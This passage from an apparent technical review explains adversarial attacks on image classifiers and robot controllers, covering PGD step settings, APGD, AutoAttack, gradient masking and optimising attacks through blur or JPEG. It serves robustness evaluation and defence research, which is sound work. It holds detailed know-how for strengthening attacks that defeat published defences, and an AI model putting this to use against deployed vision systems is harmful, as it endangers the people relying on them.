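Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss, would find significantly higher maxima than PGD. They argued that a network that withstands PGD should therefore withstand all first-order attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but expected them to be hard to find with gradient methods.

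Other attacks gave some support to the conjecture. After adversarial training, the MNIST network classified 93.2% of images correctly under 40 steps of PGD from one start, and 94.0% under 40 steps with a loss function that Carlini and Wagner proposed for their own attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% under 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

PGD runs can end at similar losses without coming close to the true maximum. If a network's gradients are misleading throughout the box, every run will fail in much the same way, and the losses will still be concentrated. In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues call this gradient masking, where the optimiser stops working but the boundaries between classes hardly move. Perturbations computed on a different network can reveal the problem because they do not use the misleading gradients. On MNIST, the best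 of these transferred attacks lowered accuracy to 95.4%, while the strongest white-box PGD attack lowered it to 89.3%, so the test showed no sign of masking.

Restarts also made more difference than the narrow loss distributions might suggest. On MNIST, going from 1 start to 20 lowered the network's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps. This can happen despite similar losses because a small difference in loss can change how the network classifies an image near a class boundary. If each start has an independent 10% chance of fooling the network on such an image, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 starts will succeed.

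This early conjecture rested on two datasets of small images, and the 100,000-start test covered only a handful of images. Later gradient attacks, such as Auto-PGD (APGD), have improved on plain PGD with fixed settings. The experiments still support the narrower conclusion that the starting point had little effect on the final loss for the networks Mądry and colleagues examined.

### What the sign discards

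The sign step gives the largest possible increase in a linear loss when each pixel has its own limit, but it moves a pixel with a gradient of 0.05 as far as one with a gradient of 0.0001. Mądry and colleagues used the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. Gradients with respect to pixels are usually tiny and vary between networks, so an attacker using raw gradients has to find a large multiplier by trial and error. Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for PGD, and from 1 to beyond 30,000 for raw gradients.

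The table compares three attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255: standard PGD, a version that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign, and a new method called raw gradient descent (RGD). It gives the network's accuracy after different numbers of steps, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The last column gives the share of pixel values at the limit of the perturbation budget after seven steps.

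| Attack | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | At the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the sign | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.84% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD with raw gradients | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.98% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 43.40% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Simply removing the sign function weakened the final attack. Yang and colleagues give two reasons. Many pixels have small gradients and hardly move, so the attack leaves part of its perturbation budget unused. Clipping after each step also discards much of the magnitude information that raw gradients were supposed to preserve.

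RGD addresses the second problem by keeping a hidden, unclipped copy of the perturbation. It clips the perturbation only when computing the gradient and when producing the final output. Suppose ε = 8 and a pixel's offset is 6. A strong gradient adds 10, and then a weak one subtracts 3. PGD with raw gradients clips 16 to 8 and then moves to 5, so the weak gradient partly undoes the effect of the strong one. RGD stores 16 and then 13, so the network receives an offset of 8 both times.

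Seven steps of RGD beat PGD in 17 of 19 combinations of network, dataset and budget, and tied in the other two. The gains were at most about 1.2 percentage points and shrank as the number of steps grew from 5 to 20. PGD with raw gradients did worse than standard PGD in 15 of the 19 cases, once by almost five points.

RGD had a larger advantage when Yang and colleagues tested the perturbed images on other networks. They computed ten-step perturbations on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with ε = 8/255. PGD fooled that network on 99.97% of images and RGD on 99.30%. On DenseNet-121, however, PGD succeeded on 54.52% and RGD on 59.42%. Similarly, in the printed-photograph experiment, the attack that did best on its own network did not do best elsewhere. These experiments did not test whether RGD perturbations also survive printing better.

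Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the sign works well. For a network with one hidden layer, they show that the gain in loss from one step cannot exceed a quantity that grows with the size of the change in the perturbation. They conclude that larger changes produce larger gains, but the theorem does not establish this. It gives only an upper limit, which a large change in a useless direction also satisfies, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

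### The sign as an adaptive step size

Tao and colleagues interpret the sign differently. Any non-zero number divided by its own absolute value gives its sign, so the sign step for pixel i is

α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

PGD is therefore an ordinary projected gradient method in which each pixel has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. This depends only on the current gradient, whereas AdaGrad, a method for training models, scales each step by all the gradients so far. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.02 at the first step and 0.001 at the second. PGD moves the pixel by α both times. If the attack instead divided by the root mean square of the two gradients, as AdaGrad does, the second step would be about 0.07α, before any general reduction in step size over time.

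Tao and colleagues warn that the step size implicit in PGD can prevent convergence even on convex problems, where every local optimum is a global one. They take this from Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, who studied sign steps as a way to reduce communication between computers during training. One of their counterexamples has just two variables. The task is to minimise

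f(x₁, x₂) = c|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with 0 < c < 1

The minimum is 0, at (0, 0). Take c = 0.5 and start at (1.5, 0.5), where f = 2. The gradient is (1.5, −0.5), so a sign step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount. With steps of 0.2, the method moves to (1.3, 0.7) and (1.1, 0.9), then alternates between (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9), where f = 1.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays at 2, so f cannot fall below 1, however small the steps. A raw gradient step from (1.5, 0.5) would lower x₁ by three times as much as it raises x₂, so the sum would shrink.

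An attacker maximises instead of minimising, but the same failure occurs when the function is negated. The example also shows how restarts can help, because a run that starts where x₁ + x₂ = 0.2 can get as low as 0.1 instead of 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues note that sign methods do converge under favourable conditions, including a smooth function and little noise in the gradients. A white-box attack on a fixed network has exact gradients, so noise is not a problem. But the loss may not be smooth, because many networks are piecewise linear and their loss has kinks like those in the example. Even when the loss is smooth, a constant step size keeps a pixel from settling at a maximum inside its range, since each step moves it by α.

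Tao and colleagues propose a method with momentum, AdaMI, and prove that it converges if the loss is concave over the whole box, which means the loss cannot dip between two maxima. They argue that this assumption is reasonable because the box is small. However, Mądry and colleagues found such dips in their 2017 experiments, so the assumption does not hold for the networks they tested.

Failure to converge matters less to an attacker than to someone who needs the exact optimum, because an attack can succeed well below the maximum loss. In an ImageNet experiment by Tao and colleagues, replacing the gradient's sign in BIM with AdaGrad's scaling raised the success rate on the network under attack only from 99.6% to 99.8%. On DenseNet-121, which the attack had not used, the rate rose from 24.9% to 28.4%.

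## How step size, number of steps and loss function change the strength of a PGD baseline

The attacker chooses the step size, number of steps, loss function and number of restarts, and these settings largely determine how close a PGD run comes to the highest loss within the budget. Poor choices can make a vulnerable network look robust, or make a new attack look stronger than it is by comparing it with a weak baseline. Most of the evidence comes from research on defences, which measures attacks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack.

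### Step size times number of steps

K steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Kα. To reach either edge of its allowed range, a pixel must be able to move ε from its original value, or up to 2ε from a random start. With ε = 8 and α = 2, this takes four steps from the original value and up to eight from a random start. The Torchattacks default of ten steps of size 2 therefore lets a pixel cross its whole range even if one step goes in the wrong direction.

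Recent papers differ widely in how much total movement their attack steps allow. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4 against classifiers of clothing images. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 steps of ε/10 against a planner that steers a simulated robot towards a goal image. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) uses steps of ε/16 against robot controllers and varies the number of steps.

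| Attack | Step size | Steps | Maximum movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, PGD | ε/10 | 10 | 1ε |
| Kurakin and colleagues, BIM at ε = 8 | ε/8 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Torchattacks, default PGD | ε/4 | 10 | 2.5ε |
| Durgule | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Bhosikar and colleagues | ε/10 | 100 | 10ε |
| Jiang, shortest run | ε/16 | 50 | 3.1ε |
| Jiang, longest run | ε/16 | 500 | 31ε |

For an attack with a random start, a value below 2 in the last column is a warning sign. Even above 2, the attack may be weak, because it also has to find a damaging combination of pixel values, and the gradient may change direction many times before it does.

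Large steps, by contrast, can overshoot the point where the loss is highest. Suppose ε = 8, a pixel starts at its original value, and the loss peaks when its offset is 3. Ten steps of 0.1 bring the offset only to 1. With steps of 2, the offset reaches 2 and then alternates between 4 and 2. With steps of 16, which is 2ε, it alternates between 8 and −8, both of which are at least 5 from the peak. A step of 2ε sends every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one edge of its range, wherever it was before.

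The best step size also depends on the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with three step sizes on dozens of published defences, using 100 steps and five restarts each time. The table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and three from later defences published in 2019 by Zhang and Wang, Mustafa and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues.

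| Network | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| Pang and colleagues | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% |

Step size hardly matters on the first network. On the second and third, the huge step of 2ε works best, although it is usually the worst. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely does not help, and that PGD with a step of 2ε acts as a kind of informed random search. An evaluator who finds that 2ε beats ε/4 should suspect gradient masking and try attacks that do not rely on gradients.

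### Confident predictions and vanishing gradients

No step size helps if the gradient is exactly zero. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class, and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ. In terms of the logits, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇J = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the network is almost certain of the correct class y, then 1 − p_y and every pᵢ in the sum are close to zero, and so is the gradient. In exact arithmetic this would not matter to PGD, which uses only the sign. But computers store numbers with limited precision. With two classes and logits of 20 and 0, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a computer can still represent. If both logits are ten times larger, the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit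 format. The computer rounds it to zero, the sign of zero is zero, and the pixel stays where it is.

Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change which class has the highest score, so the network makes the same decisions and is no more robust. But larger logits can make the gradient of the loss vanish, which weakens PGD. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Nearly all entries of its gradient were zero, and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

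Changing the loss function has a similar effect. The network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. PGD with the cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 78.94% at all three step sizes. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, PGD with steps of ε/4 left 40.28%. This loss compares the logits directly:

CW = max zᵢ − z_y, where the maximum is over the wrong classes

It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. However, it still grows with the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could cause trouble here too. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another difference between logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

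DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, and the maximum is again over the wrong classes. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all three logits are a hundred times larger. If the attack changes the logits to 4, 4.5 and 1, the loss becomes 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. A positive loss means the attack has succeeded. For a correctly classified image, the loss is between −1 and 0. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not work for a binary classifier.

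A targeted version pushes the image towards one chosen class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator differs because the original one would make the loss constant when the correct class ranks first and the target third. In that case, the numerator and denominator would cancel out.

### Auto-PGD step by step

Auto-PGD (APGD) removes the choice of step size. Croce and Hein designed it after observing that PGD with a fixed step soon stops making progress, takes no account of how many steps remain, and does not react when the loss stops rising. APGD begins with large steps to explore the whole range and shortens them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of iterations, N. For an L-infinity budget, the attack works as follows:

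1. Set the step size η to 2ε and take one ordinary sign step.
2. At each later iteration, compute an ordinary projected step, z = P(xₖ + η · sign(g)), where P is the projection and g the gradient at xₖ.
3. Combine this step with the previous movement: xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).
4. If the loss at xₖ₊₁ is the highest so far, store the image as x_max.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. After halving it, continue from x_max.
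6. After N iterations, return x_max.

The last term in line 3 is the momentum. Suppose a pixel's offset has just moved from 0 to 2, and η is 4. If its gradient is positive, the step without momentum takes the offset to 6, and the step with momentum takes it to 2 + 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.5. If its gradient is negative, the two steps lead to −2 and −0.5. Momentum makes reversals smaller, which matters most at the beginning, when the steps are very large.

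The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the N iterations, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, to a minimum of 6. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The last comes too late to affect the search, so the attack can usefully halve its step at most seven times. At ε = 8, seven halvings reduce the step from 16 to 0.125.

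APGD halves the step at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the updates since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. For the first checkpoint in a 100-iteration run, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 updates. APGD also halves the step if it did not do so at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first would miss. Suppose the loss repeatedly goes from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and then falls back to 1.0. Three out of four updates raise the loss, which satisfies the 75% requirement, but the best loss stays at 1.3, so the second condition halves the step. The search then resumes from the image with the loss of 1.3, because small steps are most useful near the best point so far.

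To test APGD, Croce and Hein ran it for between 25 and 1,000 iterations, and ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. They attacked 1,000 images on each of several adversarially trained networks. The PGD runs levelled off early at every step size, while APGD reached a higher loss for every number of iterations tested and almost always a lower robust accuracy. A large number of iterations is therefore poor evidence that an attack was strong.

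They then compared APGD on 43 networks with six versions of PGD, which used each of the three step sizes in the table above with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 35 with the DLR loss. It lost mostly on networks where steps of 2ε worked best, such as Zhang and Wang's, whose accuracy was 62.03% under APGD and 57.31% under PGD.

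The average results separate the effect of the step size from that of the loss:

| Average robust accuracy of 43 networks | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, α = ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

On average, automatic step sizes lowered robust accuracy by one or two percentage points, while replacing cross-entropy lowered it by four or five. The effects varied between networks. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, APGD left robust accuracy at 44.56%, only 0.27 points below the best plain PGD run. A reasonably tuned PGD baseline is therefore adequate for many networks, but the attacker cannot know in advance which ones.

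### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack combines APGD with two attacks that fail in different circumstances. It has four parts, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail on it:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted and without restarts.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, run once towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- A targeted version of Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
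- Square Attack, a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries, which uses no gradients.

The nine targets work much like restarts, since each sends the search in a different direction. Outside MNIST, nine targeted runs of APGD with the DLR loss beat five untargeted runs from random points in 35 of 36 comparisons. For one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy fell from 49.40% to 37.54%. Part of this gain may come from having nine runs instead of five.

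Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from published defences whose output was not random. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues, but from 66.9% to 26.93% for one from Wang and Zhang (2019) and from 64.25% to zero for an MNIST defence. For the one network without a reduction, the original evaluation had run a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, and the two results differed by 0.03 points. With enough restarts and iterations, a less refined attack can evidently match AutoAttack, but it needs much more computation.

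No single attack in AutoAttack was reliable on its own. Against a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues (2020), APGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while APGD with the untargeted DLR loss left 0.49%. Against a defence by Xiao and colleagues (2020) that used a discontinuous classifier, both versions of APGD left robust accuracy above 30% and FAB failed completely, but Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack lowered it to 8.0% on a smaller sample, below the 18.50% found with the full AutoAttack. AutoAttack's figure is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, as PGD's is.

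Later attacks have matched or beaten AutoAttack without combining several methods. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), BETA, a standard optimiser with a different objective, gives the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without restarts. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites LAFEAT, which exploits a network's intermediate layers. Researchers also run reduced versions of AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies are about 0.5 points above the official ones.

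AutoAttack is less suitable for producing an image to print or project. Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested defences with random behaviour, because its images lie on or very near the boundary between classes, where small variations undo the misclassification. APGD with cross-entropy did best of AutoAttack's four attacks against these defences. With this loss, the attack keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the image is misclassified, which helps when misclassification alone is not enough. The best loss for measuring digital robustness may therefore not be the best one for a physical baseline.

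### The leading benchmark in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, and treats the lowest robust accuracy found as the relevant figure. In April 2026, the first-placed network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 came from a 2024 paper on how robustness scales with data and network size. It had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

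The distinction matters for the second-placed entry, MeanSparse, which adds to a robust network an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, which would put it first. But RobustBench lists a best known figure of 73.10%, from APGD combined with a technique that replaces the gradient of an awkward operation with that of a smoother one. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records that a similar test lowered the MeanSparse figure from 44.78% to 42.25%, again moving it below a network that had scored lower under AutoAttack.

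*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July study of 98 networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, still reports the higher figure. It ranks MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%, because it uses the AutoAttack results. A difference of about two points was enough to change the ranking, even though AutoAttack was designed to need no tuning.

### Under-optimised attacks on robot controllers

In September 2026, Jiang found that a larger step size made a published attack on robot controllers much stronger. The controllers are networks that turn camera images into movements of a simulated arm, and the attack places an adversarial patch in the scene. Jiang retrained the patch with the same number of passes through the data, random seed and batch size, and changed only the step size. On a task in which the arm puts a can into a bin, the undefended controller succeeded in 18.5% of 200 trials with the published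 step of 0.0001, 3.0% with a step of 0.0005, and 2.5% with a step of 0.005. On a second task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, success fell from 70.0% to 47.5%.

The weak attack had made a defence look effective. This defence retrains the part of the network that processes images so that a patch changes its output less. On the can task, it recovered 44.4% of the success lost to the attack with the published step size, but only 7.3% of the success lost to the strongest version. The retraining made the gradients roughly five to ten times smaller, as intended, but PGD uses only their sign, so the attacker still took full-sized steps.

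Jiang also ran PGD directly on the camera images, with ε = 0.03 and a step size of 0.001875. The attack perturbed two of every seven images that the controller used for planning. The undefended controller succeeded in 78.0% of trials after 50 attack steps, 56.0% after 200 and 64.0% after 500. Fifty steps can move a pixel by 3.1ε, enough to cross the allowed range, but the attack was still far from full strength.

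The rise in success rate between 200 and 500 steps is too small to show that more optimisation weakened the attack. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, and the controller is partly random. Repeating one test with the same seeds shifted its success rate by 8 percentage points, as much as the gap between the two results. The paper's main comparison used the same 200-step attack and gave a success rate of 60.0%. Jiang concluded that the attack levels off by about 200 steps. These figures fit that conclusion, although samples this small could hide a modest further gain.

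Against a different type of controller, 200 attack steps reduced the controller's success rate to zero both with and without Jiang's proposed defence, so the test could not show a difference between them. With 20 steps, the defended controller succeeded in 59.5% of trials and the undefended one in 1.0%. Similarly, if a baseline attack and a new one both succeed on every image, the test needs a smaller budget or a harder task to show which is stronger.

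### Loss curves as a check on convergence

An evaluator can plot the loss after each step to see whether an attack has levelled off. Durgule recorded these curves in an August 2026 study of three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. One network was trained normally and two were trained adversarially, one at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. Durgule measured robust accuracy using 20-step PGD with three random starts, but recorded the curves from single runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

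| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness, but this is based on a comparison that mixes two attack budgets. At ε = 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so the similar curves are unsurprising. Durgule instead compares the curves with robust accuracies at ε = 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%. The experiment does show that a loss curve at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at another.

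Durgule found the number of steps before the first misclassification more informative. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step, the ε = 0.1 network's failures were spread over the run, and the ε = 0.2 network classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. This measure can also help check a baseline. If many images are first misclassified in the last few steps, a longer run would probably cause more misclassifications. A flat loss curve is weaker evidence of a strong baseline, because Croce and Hein's fixed-step runs also flattened out, well below the loss that APGD reached.

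### Settings to report

Missing attack settings can make a result impossible to interpret. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that resets certain added pixels before classifying an image, but its attacks did not account for the reset. Robust accuracy was 88.11% under 20 steps of PGD and 60.02% under 10 steps of BIM. The paper's formula for PGD starts from the original image, which makes it the same algorithm as BIM. The paper gives ε and the number of steps but not the step size, so a reader cannot tell why the shorter attack lowered accuracy so much more.

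Bhosikar and colleagues state the step size, the number of steps and the random start. Their attack ends with 20 further steps in whole pixel values, so that the result is a valid 8-bit image. At ε = 4/255, the attack cut the planner's success rate from 87.0% to 32.3%, while random noise of twice that size had no effect.

A checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 asks evaluators to use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence and verify that they have converged, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it. For a reader to check a PGD baseline, a paper needs to state:

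- ε and the step size, with the scale of the pixel values, and the number of steps.
- The starting point, the number of restarts and the rule for choosing among their results.
- The loss function, and whether the attack is targeted.
- Which image each run returns (the last, the one with the highest loss or the first misclassified) and whether the attacker rounds it to whole pixel values.
- The attack library and its version.
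- The result with several times as many steps and with at least one other step size.
- The number of test images or trials, and how much the result varies when the same test is repeated.

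## Why a fixed transform gives a weaker baseline: the argument and a two-pixel example

A PGD run with well-chosen settings can still make a weak physical baseline if the attacker leaves the transform out of the search, as many physical attacks do. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides the usual procedure into four steps: the attacker computes a perturbation digitally, manufactures it, captures it with a sensor and attacks the model with the result. A short proof shows that end-to-end optimisation can in principle never do worse than this procedure.

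### The inequality

Let δ* be the perturbation that maximises the digital loss J(x + δ, y) within the budget |δᵢ| ≤ ε. In attack-then-transform, the model receives T(x + δ*). An end-to-end attacker searches the same set of perturbations for the one that maximises the loss after T. Since δ* belongs to that set, the maximum is at least as large as the value at δ*:

J(T(x + δ*), y) ≤ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(T(x + δ), y)

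This holds for any transform, including one without a usable gradient. It also holds for every other perturbation within the budget, so it covers a PGD run that stops short of δ*. The two sides are equal when δ* also maximises the loss after T.

In transform-then-attack, the attacker fixes the transform's settings θ, such as the amount of blur, at a preset value θ₀ and optimises only δ. An attacker who can choose both has all the same options and more:

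max over δ of J(T_θ₀(x) + δ, y) ≤ max over θ and δ of J(T_θ(x) + δ, y)

The inequality holds only if the second attacker can choose θ₀ and add δ after the transform. It does not cover an attacker who controls only the blur and adds no perturbation. That attacker may do better or worse than the baseline.

### What the digital gradient leaves out

The inequality compares the best possible perturbations, but PGD finds its perturbation by following a gradient. Write z = T(x + δ) for the image that the model receives. By the chain rule, the gradient for the end-to-end attack is

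∇_δ J(T(x + δ), y) = Dᵀ ∇_z J(z, y)

D is the Jacobian of T at x + δ, a table of how fast each output pixel changes as each input pixel increases. It has one row per output pixel and one column per input pixel. Multiplying by its transpose, Dᵀ, adds up each input pixel's effects on the loss through all the output pixels it influences.

The digital attack uses ∇J(x + δ, y) instead. This gradient lacks the factor Dᵀ, and the attacker computes it at the file image rather than the image the model receives. BIM and PGD use only the sign of each entry, so these differences matter only where they change a sign. D is the identity when the transform adds the same brightness to every pixel, and a positive multiple of the identity when it raises the contrast. In both cases Dᵀ changes no signs, although the gradient may still differ because the model receives a different image. Blur mixes neighbouring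 pixels, so its Dᵀ can reverse signs.

### Two pixels and a blur

Suppose an image has two pixels and the loss rises with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient of the score is w = (3, −2), and the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. Without blur, the attacker does best by raising the first pixel by ε and lowering the second by ε, which increases the score by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε.

Suppose blur replaces both pixels with their average, so all four entries of D are 0.5. The digital perturbation (ε, −ε) becomes (0, 0) and doesn't change the score. The end-to-end gradient is Dᵀw = (0.5, 0.5), because each input pixel contributes half its change to each output. The end-to-end attacker therefore raises both pixels by ε. The blur leaves (ε, ε) unchanged, and the score rises by 3ε − 2ε = ε.

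Under a milder blur, each output keeps 0.75 of its own pixel and takes 0.25 from the other. The end-to-end gradient is (1.75, −0.75), which has the same signs as w, so both attackers choose (ε, −ε). The blur shrinks this to (0.5ε, −0.5ε), and both gain 2.5ε. The blur halves the digital attack's effect, but no other perturbation within the budget would do better. A large drop in success after a transform therefore does not show that end-to-end optimisation would have helped.

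| Share kept from own pixel | End-to-end gradient | Gain of digital attack | Gain of end-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no blur) | (3, −2) | 5ε | 5ε |
| 0.75 | (1.75, −0.75) | 2.5ε | 2.5ε |
| 0.6 | (1, 0) | ε | ε |
| 0.55 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5ε | ε |
| 0.5 (full averaging) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | ε |

The two attacks choose different pixel changes when a, the share of its own pixel that each output keeps, falls below 0.6. The blur multiplies any difference between the two changes by 2a − 1 and leaves their average intact. Moving the pixels in opposite directions gains 5ε(2a − 1), while moving them together gains ε for any a. Moving them together is therefore better when a is below 0.6, but an attacker who ignores the blur cannot know this.

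Blur can also raise the score by itself, which illustrates the second inequality. If the pixels start at 100 and 120, mild blur changes them to 105 and 115, and the score rises from 60 to 85. Full averaging raises it from 60 to 110. With ε = 8, a transform-then-attack baseline with mild blur gains 25 from the blur and 40 from the perturbation, for a total of 65. An attacker who also chooses the blur can use full averaging and gain 50 + 40 = 90. An attacker who controls only the blur gains 50, which is less than this baseline's 65 but more than the 40 gained by a baseline whose preset is no blur.

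In a real image, opposite changes to neighbouring pixels belong to the fine, high-frequency detail that blur and JPEG compression remove. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) shows that BIM adds such detail. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) recommends that the optimisation include the filters that remove it. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) includes JPEG compression in the optimisation, so that the optimiser can move the perturbation into the low and middle frequencies that JPEG preserves. This move corresponds to switching from (ε, −ε) to (ε, ε) in the example.

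### How much the baseline loses in practice

Ignoring a transform weakens an attack by anywhere from almost nothing to a large factor. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured this effect in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* for software steps that prepare an image for a classifier. Their attacks are black-box and use only the predicted label. They search for the smallest perturbation, by Euclidean length, that changes this label, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. The table gives the average perturbation length for the HopSkipJump attack on an ImageNet classifier, with and without knowledge of the preprocessing. Without any preprocessing, the average was 3.6.

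| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Reduce to 4 bits per value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Perturbation wasted on discarded pixels explains the first two gaps almost completely. Cropping discards the border, and nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only about 5% of the pixels. If an attack spreads its perturbation evenly over the whole image, the perturbation's Euclidean length grows in proportion to the image's width. The expected ratios are therefore 256/224, or 1.14, for cropping and 1,024/224, or 4.6, for resizing, and the measured ratios are 1.14 and 4.5. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so changing the discarded pixels would not reduce how much the attack could change the others. We should therefore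 not expect these two gaps to carry over to BIM or PGD.

The inequality compares two attacks after the same transform, and does not imply that the transform makes the model harder to attack. In the JPEG result, for example, the attack that accounted for compression needed a smaller perturbation (1.5) than the attack on the bare classifier (3.6).

At the other extreme, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports a very small effect from the standard preprocessing of the models it tested. When iterative FGSM examples computed on one network were tried on others, average accuracy was 86.16% without the preprocessing and 87.79% with it. This 1.6-point difference is the transform's effect on one set of images. The paper did not measure how much an end-to-end attack would recover.

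### When the end-to-end attack can still lose

The inequality is exact, but only under conditions that experiments often fail to meet. One condition is that both attacks have the same budget, measured in the same place. In the two-pixel example, mild blur halves the digital perturbation. If a researcher limits the change in the blurred image to ε, the digital attacker can use 2ε in the file and gain 5ε. An end-to-end attacker limited to ε in the file gains only 2.5ε, so the digital attack appears twice as strong because it had twice the budget.

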